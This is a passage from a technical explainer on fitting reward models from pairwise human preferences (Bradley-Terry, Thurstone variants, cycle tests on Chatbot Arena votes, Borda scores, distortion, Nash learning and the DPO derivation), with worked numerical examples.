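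Noise also makes the size of a reward gap measurable. Annotators who never made a mistake would always pick A over B and B over C, and rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would fit their choices as well as 2, 1 and 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than noiseless ones, because the rate of mistakes depends on how far apart the two responses' rewards are. They caution that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

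Real datasets often have only one label per pair, which is not enough to estimate a choice rate. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a single label gives the direction of a preference but not its strength, so the strength has to come from how the network generalises between pairs. They add a second signal, such as response time, on the theory that people decide faster when the difference is large. Because some annotators are faster than others, the method ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as one annotator's labels. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Kaufmann and colleagues measure success by correlating the absolute sizes of true and predicted reward gaps over random pairs, a score that ignores both shift and scale. Computing this score exactly requires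 the true rewards, which are known only in simulation.

### When the noise is unknown too

Bradley-Terry fixes the noise to be the same for every response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a version of Thurstone's model in which each response has its own average reward r and its own standard deviation s, which is large when people disagree about it:

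P(A over B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ).

Adding a constant to every r still leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, and now so does multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number. The level and the scale are therefore both arbitrary. With few responses, fixing them is not enough to determine the remaining parameters. Three responses, for example, have three averages and three standard deviations, so four unknowns remain after fixing the level and the scale, but there are only three preference probabilities to determine them.

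Fang and colleagues resolve this by asking about responses one at a time. For each response, a judge decides whether it clears a low bar τ₁ and whether it clears a higher bar τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of clearing them, and z₁ and z₂ are the points where the normal curve Φ reaches those probabilities, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If the bars are at 0 and 1, a response that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives an average r = 1 and a spread s = 1. A response that clears them 69% and 50% of the time has the same average but twice the spread. One bar wouldn't be enough to determine both, since a response can clear it 84% of the time with a modest average and a small spread or with a high average and a large spread. The distance between the bars becomes the unit of reward. If judges apply the same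 bars to every prompt, their answers also remove the prompt shift, which no number of same-prompt comparisons could do.

In the experiments, the judges were an existing reward model or a large language model. Fang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, and tested them on RewardBench. Plain Bradley-Terry scored 71.7%, the model with unknown noise and no anchors 73.2%, and the three anchored versions between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark of human preferences, both versions anchored by a language model scored below Bradley-Terry. The gains on RewardBench may come partly from the judges' knowledge of quality, which the anchor labels pass on, and not only from fixing the scale. The fitted averages and spreads were strongly correlated without anchors and much less so with them, which is better evidence that the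 anchors work as intended.

### When a finite fit exists

When a Bradley-Terry model gives each response its own reward, a finite fit exists exactly when, however the responses are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The fit is then unique once a convention fixes the level of the rewards. L. R. Ford proved this condition in 1957, and Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) restate it in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*.

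The condition can fail because no one has compared the two groups. The comparison graph, which links any two responses that annotators have compared, then splits into separate pieces. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes, no amount of data can then rank a response in one piece against a response in another. The prompt shift is an example, because annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so the responses to each prompt form a separate piece.

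Even when the comparison graph is connected, no finite rewards maximize the likelihood if one group of responses wins every comparison with the rest. For example, if A's only comparisons are 20 wins against B, the likelihood keeps rising as A's reward grows. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the result as estimated probabilities of 0 or 1, and give a procedure that uses the graph of wins to find the responses responsible.

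How likely is this to happen by chance? *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a finite fit exists, for a connected graph:

1 − n(n − 1)·( κ/(1 + κ) )^L,

where n is the number of responses, L is the smallest number of labels on any compared pair, and κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest values of e^r. In the example κ is 7.39, and the bound guarantees a finite fit with probability 0.53 at 20 labels per pair and 0.99 at 50. It is cautious, because it requires both responses in every pair to win at least once. Direct calculation gives 0.98 with only ten labels per pair. With a single label per pair, however, a finite fit exists only if the three labels form a circle, which has probability 0.13.

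A prompt with two responses and one label never meets the condition, and many preference datasets consist mostly of such prompts. A reward network can still learn from them because it scores every response with the same weights. Butler and Whelan note that Bradley-Terry is a special case of logistic regression, which can fail in a similar way. If the rewards are weighted sums of features and some choice of weights orders every recorded pair correctly, doubling those weights always improves the likelihood. A large network can order every pair correctly by memorising its training labels, so developers stop training early or penalise large rewards.

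Such a penalty guarantees a finite answer, but with unanimous labels the penalty also decides the size of the gap. Adding half an imaginary win to each side of a 20–0 record gives a gap of log(20.5/0.5), or 3.7. Adding a full win to each side gives 3.0. (Unanimous labels have a further effect on policies trained directly on comparisons, which depends on the reference policy.)

### How many labels a gap needs

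When the fit is finite and the labels are independent, the standard error of a reward gap estimated from n labels on one pair is about

1 / √( n·p·(1 − p) ),

where p is the preference probability. With 100 labels and a true gap of 1, this is 1/√(100 × 0.731 × 0.269), or 0.23. A 95% interval would run from about 0.55 to 1.45. To cut the standard error to 0.1, the developer would need about 510 labels on this one pair.

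| True gap | Better response wins | Standard error, 100 labels | Chance that all 100 labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.75 | 16% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2.0 | 78% |

When the gap between two responses is large, it is easy to tell which is better but hard to measure the gap, because the evidence about its size comes from the rare labels that favour the worse response. (The standard error in the last two rows is only a rough guide, since unanimous labels give no finite estimate.) A small gap can be measured more precisely, but it is harder to tell which response is better. If the true gap is 0.1, the better response wins 52.5% of the time, and the developer needs about 1,600 labels before the gap is twice its standard error.

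Comparisons with other responses also help estimate the gap between A and B. With 100 labels on each of the three pairs in the example, the standard error of that gap falls from 0.23 to 0.19, because the gaps from A to C and from B to C give a second estimate. If the developer samples the responses from the reference policy instead, only 11% of the 300 labels compare A with B, and the standard error rises to 0.28. To match the even design's precision, the developer would need about 2.1 times as many labels.

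The choice of zero also affects the error bars on individual rewards. Wu and colleagues prove that setting the sum of the rewards to zero minimizes the total variance of the estimates. They illustrate this with a survey in which 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. A standard software package fixed the score of the first activity on the list, "Virtual Meeting", at zero. That activity had appeared in only eight comparisons, and the uncertainty about it spread to all the others, making their error bars very wide. Setting the sum to zero instead moved the wide error bar back to "Virtual Meeting". The error bar on the difference between any two activities is the same under both conventions, which is a good reason to report differences.

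### Margin and connectivity

These calculations cover a handful of responses with separate rewards. For a reward network, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify two quantities that govern how well a fit orders new pairs. The margin of a pair is its true reward gap. The connectivity λ of a dataset is

λ = the smallest value, over all candidate rewards f and g, of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g).

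Here Δf is the difference between the values f assigns to the two responses in a pair. The average in the numerator is over the pairs that annotators compare, while the variance in the denominator is taken prompt by prompt over the responses on which the developer will use the reward. If two candidate rewards disagree about those responses, λ measures how much of the disagreement must appear in the comparisons. When λ is zero, some disagreements can have no effect on the labels.

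For separate rewards, λ depends only on the comparison graph and the weight on each link. If the developer cares equally about all three responses in the example, λ is 3 when annotators see the pairs equally often and 1.47 when the reference policy generates the pairs. Connectivity is about half as high under the reference policy, which is consistent with the doubling of labels found above.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the fitted gaps is at most a constant times C/λ, where C grows with the flexibility of the network and shrinks with the number of labels. A pair can come out in the wrong order only if the error in its gap is at least as large as the gap itself. For any threshold t above zero, this gives

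accuracy ≥ P(|true gap| ≥ t) − D·C / (t²·λ),

with D another constant. The result assumes bounded rewards and a network that can represent the true one. Because the constants are unspecified, it can suggest which of two ways of collecting data is better but not how many labels to buy.

Their synthetic experiments mostly agree with the theory. Using 16 items and a small neural network, they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest margins. Accuracy rose, especially with few labels and on the closest pairs. They then varied how they drew the rejected responses. Very easy and very hard rejected responses both lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

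Using real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear rewards on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter language model, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on prompts from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Average fitted margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
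| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beats the first two datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. But four datasets are weak evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also benefits from matching the test prompts. In addition, the margins in the table are fitted, whereas the theory concerns the true margins, which nobody knows for real data.

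### Checks on a fitted reward

A developer can test most of these points before using the reward:

- Draw the graph of wins for each prompt with several responses, and look for separate pieces and for groups that never lose or never win. For a network, watch for reward gaps that keep growing while the loss on unseen comparisons gets worse.
- Compare each response's recorded wins with the number the fitted rewards predict. With separate rewards and no penalty the two should match, and a mismatch means that the optimiser hasn't finished.
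- Add a random number to all the rewards on each prompt and rerun whatever uses them. If a filter or a ranking of models changes, it depends on the prompt shift.
- Collect repeated labels on a sample of pairs, from every group of annotators. Plotting one group's log-odds against another's gives a line whose slope is the ratio of their sharpness, provided both groups value the responses alike. Without such shared pairs, merging two datasets mixes two units of reward.
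- Compute error bars by resampling whole prompts or whole annotators, since labels from one person or one ranking aren't independent.
- Check that the compared pairs cover the kinds of response the reward will have to score. After training, the policy may write texts that the reference policy almost never produced, and the comparisons may contain little evidence about them.

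## Checking whether one reward can explain the comparisons

All of these checks assume that annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. A developer can test that assumption without knowing the true rewards if annotators have compared three or more responses to the same prompt.

### The cycle test

Write ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds that annotators pick A over B. Under Bradley-Terry these equal r(A) − r(B), so going once around a triangle of responses gives

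ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = r(A) − r(B) + r(B) − r(C) + r(C) − r(A) = 0.

If one reward explains the comparisons, the log-odds around any cycle sum to zero, because each item's reward is added once and subtracted once. In the running example, the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, so they must be 2 for A over C, which means A beats C 88% of the time. If annotators pick A over C only 70% of the time, the log-odds for that pair are 0.85 and the sum around the triangle is 1 + 1 − 0.85 = 1.15. No three rewards can produce these log-odds, even though the majorities consistently rank A above B and both above C.

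Xing proves the converse, that if all the cycle sums are zero, some set of rewards fits every pair exactly. To find these rewards, we set one response's reward to zero and add up log-odds along a path of compared pairs to each other response. Every path to a given response leads to the same reward because the cycle sums are zero.

The number of independent cycles in a connected comparison graph is the number of compared pairs minus the number of responses, plus one. Three responses with all three pairs compared give one cycle, and four responses with all six pairs compared give three. A prompt with a single compared pair has no cycles, so separate rewards fit it perfectly whatever the annotators prefer. Developers therefore usually have to collect extra comparisons to run the test.

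The test also needs many labels. With 100 labels on each pair in the example, the standard error of the cycle sum is 0.39, so a surplus of 1.15 is clear evidence against Bradley-Terry. With 20 labels per pair, the standard error is 0.86, and chance could easily produce the same surplus. Pooling the evidence from many prompts is more practical than testing each one.

A nonzero sum doesn't rule out every kind of reward, because the test assumes the logistic curve. If annotators followed the matched Thurstone model instead, the sum would be −0.10. A sum of zero also doesn't show that the fitted reward measures quality, since a consistent taste for a familiar format would give the same result.

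### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The items compared are whole models, so the test uses one score per model instead of one reward per response. The public dataset has 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 15,001 votes across 74 pairs of 32 models, which gives 43 independent cycles.

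The analysis splits the 74 observed log-odds into a part that 32 scores can reproduce and a leftover part that runs around cycles. The leftover made up 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds. Some leftover is inevitable, because a limited number of votes never matches the underlying probabilities exactly. Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model, used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes, keeping the number of votes on each pair the same, and repeated the calculation on each set. The simulated leftover averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one set in twenty. The p-value for the observed 4.2% was 0.008.

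The votes therefore depart slightly from Bradley-Terry. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with a model that uses every pair's observed win rate, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Part of that loss is sampling noise, and Xing's rough correction reduces it to 0.0013 bits. Near an even split, that remaining loss corresponds to a win-rate error of about 2 percentage points.

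The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200. It weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06 on the same pairs) and disappeared when Xing also included sparsely compared pairs. With so many triangles, no single one stood out from chance. Xing describes the finding as a rejection of every scalar score, which is slightly too strong because the test assumes a logistic curve. However, the normal curve is so close to the logistic over this range that the choice between them probably can't account for the excess.

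The votes come from many users and many kinds of prompt. One model may beat another mainly on coding questions and lose to a third mainly on poetry, which can create cycles even if a separate reward for each prompt would fit the votes perfectly. So the study shows that one score per model doesn't quite explain the votes, but it doesn't show how well a reward network explains comparisons on a single prompt.

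### What the fit recovers when the test fails

Developers can fit Bradley-Terry whether or not the data pass the test. If annotators pick A over B with probability p and the fitted rewards imply probability q, the average penalty per label on that pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This equals a quantity that depends only on p plus the KL divergence from p to q, treating each as the bias of a coin. Averaging over pairs gives the result that Pukdee and colleagues prove for the whole loss:

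average loss = constant + Σ (share of comparisons on the pair) × KL(annotators' probability ‖ fitted probability).

With enough labels, the fit therefore converges on the Bradley-Terry model closest to the annotators' choices, where the comparison distribution decides how much an error on each pair counts. (A network that can't represent that model settles for a further approximation.)

The triangle with a surplus of 1.15 shows how much the weights matter. The last column below uses the mix of pairs that the reference policy generates in the running example.

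| Pair | Annotators | Fit, pairs equally common | Fit, pairs from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 65% | 59% |
| B over C | 73% | 65% | 71% |
| A over C | 70% | 78% | 77% |

With equal weights, all three probabilities are wrong by the same amount. When the reference policy generates the pairs, B against C is six times as common as A against B, and the error for B against C is one sixth as large as the error for A against B. The fitted gap between A and B falls from 0.63 to 0.34, although every annotator chooses as before. The source of the responses always affects how precisely a developer can estimate each gap, but it changes the rewards that unlimited data would give only when Bradley-Terry is false.

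In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues took choices that followed Bradley-Terry and altered them so that no reward could fit them, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the preference probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the original choices but was still 6.6 points for the altered ones, because more comparisons can't remove the error caused by fitting Bradley-Terry to choices that don't follow it.

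### Chosen and rejected responses from separate sources

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition for a perfect fit, which is equivalent to the cycle test. It uses the ratio of how often A is chosen over B in the data to how often B is chosen over A. A reward fits exactly if and only if there is a positive function h such that this ratio equals h(A)/h(B) for every compared pair. The reward is then log h.

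One way to satisfy the condition is to draw the chosen and rejected responses independently. Let p₊(y) be the probability that the chosen response is y, and p₋(y) the probability that the rejected one is. The pair with A chosen and B rejected then has probability p₊(A)·p₋(B), and the reverse has p₊(B)·p₋(A). Dividing one by the other gives

odds of A over B = ( p₊(A)/p₋(A) ) / ( p₊(B)/p₋(B) ), so r(y) = log( p₊(y)/p₋(y) ).

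Developers create data of this kind when they take the chosen responses from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. Suppose the rejected responses come from the reference policy, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the chosen ones come from a better writer, with probabilities 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28. The formula gives rewards of 1.22, 0.24 and −0.76, which are the running example's rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each lowered by about 0.77. Pukdee and colleagues note that the formula resembles DPO, which uses a similar ratio to compare the trained policy with the reference policy.

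The reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response, so a perfect fit here doesn't mean that anyone has judged the texts. If the strong model opens every answer with the same greeting, the greeting raises the reward.

Independence between the chosen and rejected responses is sufficient for a perfect fit but not necessary. In the running example, annotators follow Bradley-Terry exactly, but the responses are dependent because the developer discards pairs of identical responses, so a chosen A rules out a rejected A. Strong dependence is still a warning sign. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of someone editing the rejected response to produce the chosen one. The comparison may then depend on a detail that would matter little if either response were compared with any other text.

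### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

A misspecified model can get the order of the responses wrong as well as the sizes of the gaps between them. Xing constructs a case in which responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators favour the better response in every pair, but the strength of their preference doesn't match the size of the gap. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C. This could happen if the flaw in C is obvious beside B but hard to notice beside A.

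When all pairs are equally common and ε is small, the fitted rewards are about 2.7ε for A, 3.3ε for B and 0 for C, so B ranks above A. At ε = 0.4, the full calculation gives the following.

| Pair | Annotators | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

B gets the highest reward because the fit matches each response's total number of wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, for an average of 64%. No single reward can reproduce both A's narrow wins and B's large win over C, and the fit puts A and B in the wrong order to reduce its errors on the other comparisons.

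The ranking depends on which pairs annotators see. If more than about 42% of the comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split evenly among the other pairs, the fitted model ranks A first. If the reference policy from the running example generates the pairs, the error grows, and the fitted model predicts that B beats A 66% of the time. A developer who used that reward to choose between A and B would pick B, even though annotators prefer A in 60% of their comparisons of the two.

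### When people disagree

Xing's example concerns how annotators judge, but similar failures arise when they judge accurately and want different things. Suppose 70% of annotators favour A by 1 and 30% favour B by 4, each choosing according to Bradley-Terry. A then wins

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 0.512 + 0.005 = 51.7%

of the comparisons, and the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.07. On average, however, B is better by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. The logistic curve flattens out for strong preferences. An annotator who favours B by 4 already picks it 98% of the time, so favouring it by 8 would hardly add another vote.

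The cycle test can't detect this, because two responses can't form a cycle. No other method that uses only anonymous choices can detect it either, because a population in which everyone favours A by 0.07 would produce the same 51.7%, and in that population A is better on average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, that without information about who gave which label, no amount of data is enough to determine the ranking by average reward.

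Averaging the rewards assumes that everyone's are measured in the same units. The 30% may favour B by only 1 but have four times the annotator sharpness of the others. Their choices would be the same, but the average would favour A by 0.4. To claim that B is better, one has to assume that a reward gap of 4 for one person means four times as much as a gap of 1 for another.

Shirali and colleagues defend averaging people's rewards against alternatives such as choosing the response that does best for the worst-off group. Comparisons fix each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off, but it raises every response's average by the same amount, so the ranking by average stays the same. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages give a ranking that doesn't depend on these constants.

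Even a little information about annotators helps. If the developer has pairs of labels from the same person, it becomes possible to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct the predicted choice probability:

P(A over B) ≈ σ(m) + ½·σ″(m)·V,

where m is the average gap between A and B, V is its variance across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the example m is −0.5 and V is 5.25. Without the correction, an average gap of −0.5 predicts that A wins 38% of the time. With it the prediction is 53%, close to the actual 51.7%, so a narrow majority for A is no longer evidence that A is better on average. The approximation works well here, but it uses only the variance and could fail for populations with a few extreme members.

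If every type of annotator labels every pair, a method that trains the policy directly can find the policy that is best on average. Shirali and colleagues show that such a method has to ignore all pairs on which the types disagree. They conclude that it is more efficient to fit a separate reward for each type and average the results, although this requires training and storing several reward models.

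### Borda scores

The Borda score of a response is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the same pool. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when responses are drawn independently from one pool, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparisons from a mixed population ranks them in the order of their Borda scores. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to DPO.

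The reason is that the fit matches wins. If μ(y) is the share of response y in the pool, the fitted rewards satisfy

Borda(A) = Σ μ(y) · σ( r(A) − r(y) )

for every response A. The right-hand side rises with r(A) and has the same form for each response, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward. If everyone shares one reward, the Borda order is also the order of that reward. If they don't, the order depends on μ.

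Shirali and colleagues show how sensitive the fitted ranking can be to the pool of responses being compared. In their example, half the annotators give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. If the third response makes up 2% of the pool and the other two share the rest equally, the fit ranks the second response highest. If the third makes up 4%, the fit ranks the first highest. This small change reverses the order because the first two are almost tied when compared directly, but the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it 52% of the time. Collecting more data won't remove this dependence on the pool.

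Borda scores also favour compromises. In another of their examples, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Medium has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. However, it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other lengths, and such a small difference would hardly change a policy that is substantially penalised for diverging from its reference policy.

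Shirali and colleagues used real data from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated each political group's rewards for the five possible answers. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda score and "not at all likely" the highest average reward, and a moderate change to the pool altered the Borda winner. The effect can therefore arise from realistic patterns of disagreement. The result is weaker evidence about language models, because survey answers aren't rival responses to a prompt and the rewards come from an assumed choice model.

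### How much average value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the result can get by a method's distortion. This is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best available policy's average value to that of the policy the method chooses. They assume that each person gives every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by Bradley-Terry, with the same annotator sharpness k for everyone. At k = 4.6, people pick a response they value at 1 over one they value at 0 in 99% of comparisons.

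If each person gives one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

k / (4σ(k) − 2),

which is 2.34 at k = 4.6 and close to k/2 when k is large. The proof hides a good response among many worse ones. Let 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. At k = 4.6 every comparison comes out even. The special response is worth 0.19 on average and the others 0.08, but nothing in the labels distinguishes it.

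Fitting a reward and maximising it can do worse. If the developer draws responses independently from one pool and sets no limit on how far the policy may move, the distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or 5.5 at k = 4.6. The distortion grows at least in proportion to k. DPO has the same distortion as reward fitting in this analysis.

Limiting the divergence from π_ref makes the worst case much worse, because the limit can rule out the responses on which the fitted reward is most accurate. The example below adapts the construction of Gölz and colleagues, with k = 4.6. X is a passable response, Y appeals to a small minority, and Z is excellent.

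| Response | Value to 95% of people | Value to 5% of people | Average value | Wins against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.0% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

Suppose annotators pick X over Y 70% of the time, and Z is a hundred times as common as X or Y among the responses they compare. Almost all the evidence about X and Y then comes from comparisons with Z. Y does slightly better than X in those comparisons, so the fit gives Y a higher reward. This misranking would do no harm if the policy could always answer with Z, which has the highest reward.

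Suppose the reference policy divides nearly all its probability equally between X and Y, and almost never writes Z. A divergence limit of log 2 (about 0.69) allows the trained policy to answer always with X or always with Y, but not to make Z common. Maximising the fitted reward makes it choose Y, with an average value of about 0.05, although choosing X would give 0.21. Gölz and colleagues show that the ratio between the achievable value and the value obtained can grow exponentially with k in such cases.

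The exponential example from Gölz and colleagues requires a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the policy can give. Reusing comparisons of responses from a different model can create this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how large the distortion can be when the reference policy itself generates the responses, as in the original DPO procedure. The exponential example doesn't apply in that case, but the lower bound that grows with k still does.

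How responses are paired also matters. If the choice of one response affects which response it is compared with, the Borda rule no longer applies, and the distortion of reward fitting can be arbitrarily large at any fixed k. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its ranking may be exposed to the same problem. All these results are for worst cases, though, and don't estimate how much value typical training loses.

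### Nash learning from human feedback

The main alternative is to do without a reward, as in Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. It sets up a game in which two policies each produce a response, and each policy's payoff is the probability that its response is preferred. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can increase its payoff by changing its policy. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy within the divergence limit.

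In Xing's example, A beats both other responses, so with no divergence limit the equilibrium policy always answers with A, while the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. With three annotators whose majorities are circular, so that each response beats the next one in two thirds of comparisons, the equilibrium policy gives each response one third of the time. The game's equilibrium depends on each pair's win rate, not on how often the pair appears. The comparison distribution therefore affects how precisely the equilibrium is estimated but not the equilibrium itself, provided annotators have compared every pair.

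Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without a divergence limit. Their argument puts straight lines above and below the logistic curve. For any two policies, the win rate of the first over the second is at most

½ + k·( V₁/4 − c·V₂ ), with c = (σ(k) − ½)/k,

where V₁ and V₂ are their average values. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against the best available policy, so V₁/4 must be at least c·V₂. The ratio V₂/V₁ is therefore at most 1/(4c), which equals the lower bound of k/(4σ(k) − 2). The proof carries over to the usual KL penalty, if the comparison is with policies that diverge no further from π_ref than the one that training produces.

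This guarantee doesn't ensure that the chosen response has the highest average value. When 70% of people favour A by 1 and 30% favour B by 4, B has the higher average value, but Nash learning chooses A because A wins 51.7% of the time. Without a limit on divergence from the reference policy, it always outputs A, however narrow the majority.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) identifies a related problem. Suppose 51% of users prefer A, 49% prefer B, and each user chooses from several responses. A policy trained by Nash learning can collapse to A alone, so the additional responses are copies and the 49% never see the one they prefer. A policy that mixed A and B equally would include a given user's favourite in 87.5% of sets of three. Cai and Zheng prove that in some cases taking more samples from the Nash policy barely raises its guaranteed win rate above a half. They propose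 a game with more players, whose equilibrium wins at least m/(m + 1) of the time when users pick from m samples, or 75% for three, and show that no method can guarantee more. Reward maximisation also tends to collapse, so this is more a reason to value variety than to return to Bradley-Terry.

Nash learning is also harder to carry out. A reward network scores one response at a time, so ranking 100 candidates takes 100 evaluations. A pairwise preference model takes two responses at once, and 100 candidates form 4,950 pairs. Training must then find an equilibrium, often by training the policy against itself, instead of maximizing a fixed reward.

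The difficulty increases for tasks with many steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods of this kind have consistently outperformed reward maximisation on short tasks but are inefficient on long ones. It describes a new setting in which an exact solution can be found in time polynomial in the number of situations and actions. Preferences in that setting apply to single actions in particular situations, which is a different kind of judgement from comparing two whole conversations.

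Colaço Carr and colleagues also note that a single annotator's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose an annotator compares responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Response A ranks first in accuracy, second in clarity and third in brevity. B ranks second, third and first on the same features, and C ranks third, first and second. The annotator then prefers A to B for accuracy and clarity, B to C for accuracy and brevity, and C to A for clarity and brevity. Separating annotators into groups won't remove this cycle, but asking about each feature separately would.

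### Keeping Bradley-Terry as an approximation

Bradley-Terry's errors may be small enough to accept in return for a much simpler method. The best evidence here comes from the Chatbot Arena votes, where the misfit is about 2 percentage points near an even split. A single reward is also easy to inspect and to apply to new responses. When a developer uses it only to pick the best of several candidates, their order has to be right, but the size of the gaps doesn't. Theory also supports the model where its assumptions hold. Pukdee and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who extend error bounds for Bradley-Terry to rewards computed by neural networks. Replacing the reward with a game wouldn't help where the main difficulty is that some people care much more than others.

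A low average misfit is weaker evidence that the reward ranks closely matched responses correctly. Xing's reversed ranking at ε = 0.4 produces a misfit of 0.06 bits per comparison, about 18 times the uncorrected figure for Chatbot Arena. But at ε = 0.08, where A beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 60%, the same reversal produces only about 0.003 bits. An average over the comparison distribution can also be low despite a large error on a pair that annotators rarely see, and the policy may produce those responses after training.

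A developer can check for both problems on a modest sample of prompts. The sample should have at least three responses to each prompt, every pair labelled more than once, and a record of who gave each label. Cycle sums pooled over the sample show whether a single reward fits. Refitting the reward with different weights on the pairs shows whether the misfit changes any ranking that matters. The developer can use the annotators' identities to distinguish a near-tie that everyone perceives from an even split between people with strong, opposite preferences.

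## Writing preference probabilities in terms of a policy and its reference

Once a developer accepts that one reward describes the comparisons well enough, the next task is to find the policy that best balances that reward against the KL penalty. This policy has an exact formula. Solving that formula for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives DPO.

### The best policy for a given reward

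For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The derivation in Rafailov and colleagues takes three steps:

1. Write r(y) as β·log e^(r(y)/β) and merge the two sums. The objective becomes −β Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / (π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)) ).
2. The weights π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) don't sum to 1, so divide them by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β). This gives a policy, π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z.
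3. In terms of π*, the objective is β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term of the last expression is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and its score is β·log Z. A 2026 treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes it as the reference policy tilted by the exponentiated reward. At β = 1, the running example gives:

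| Response | Reference probability | e^r | Product | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.343 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.279 |

The products add up to Z = 2.154, so the best possible score is log 2.154, or 0.768. The even split from the first section scored 0.760, and the shortfall of 0.008 equals the split's divergence from π*.

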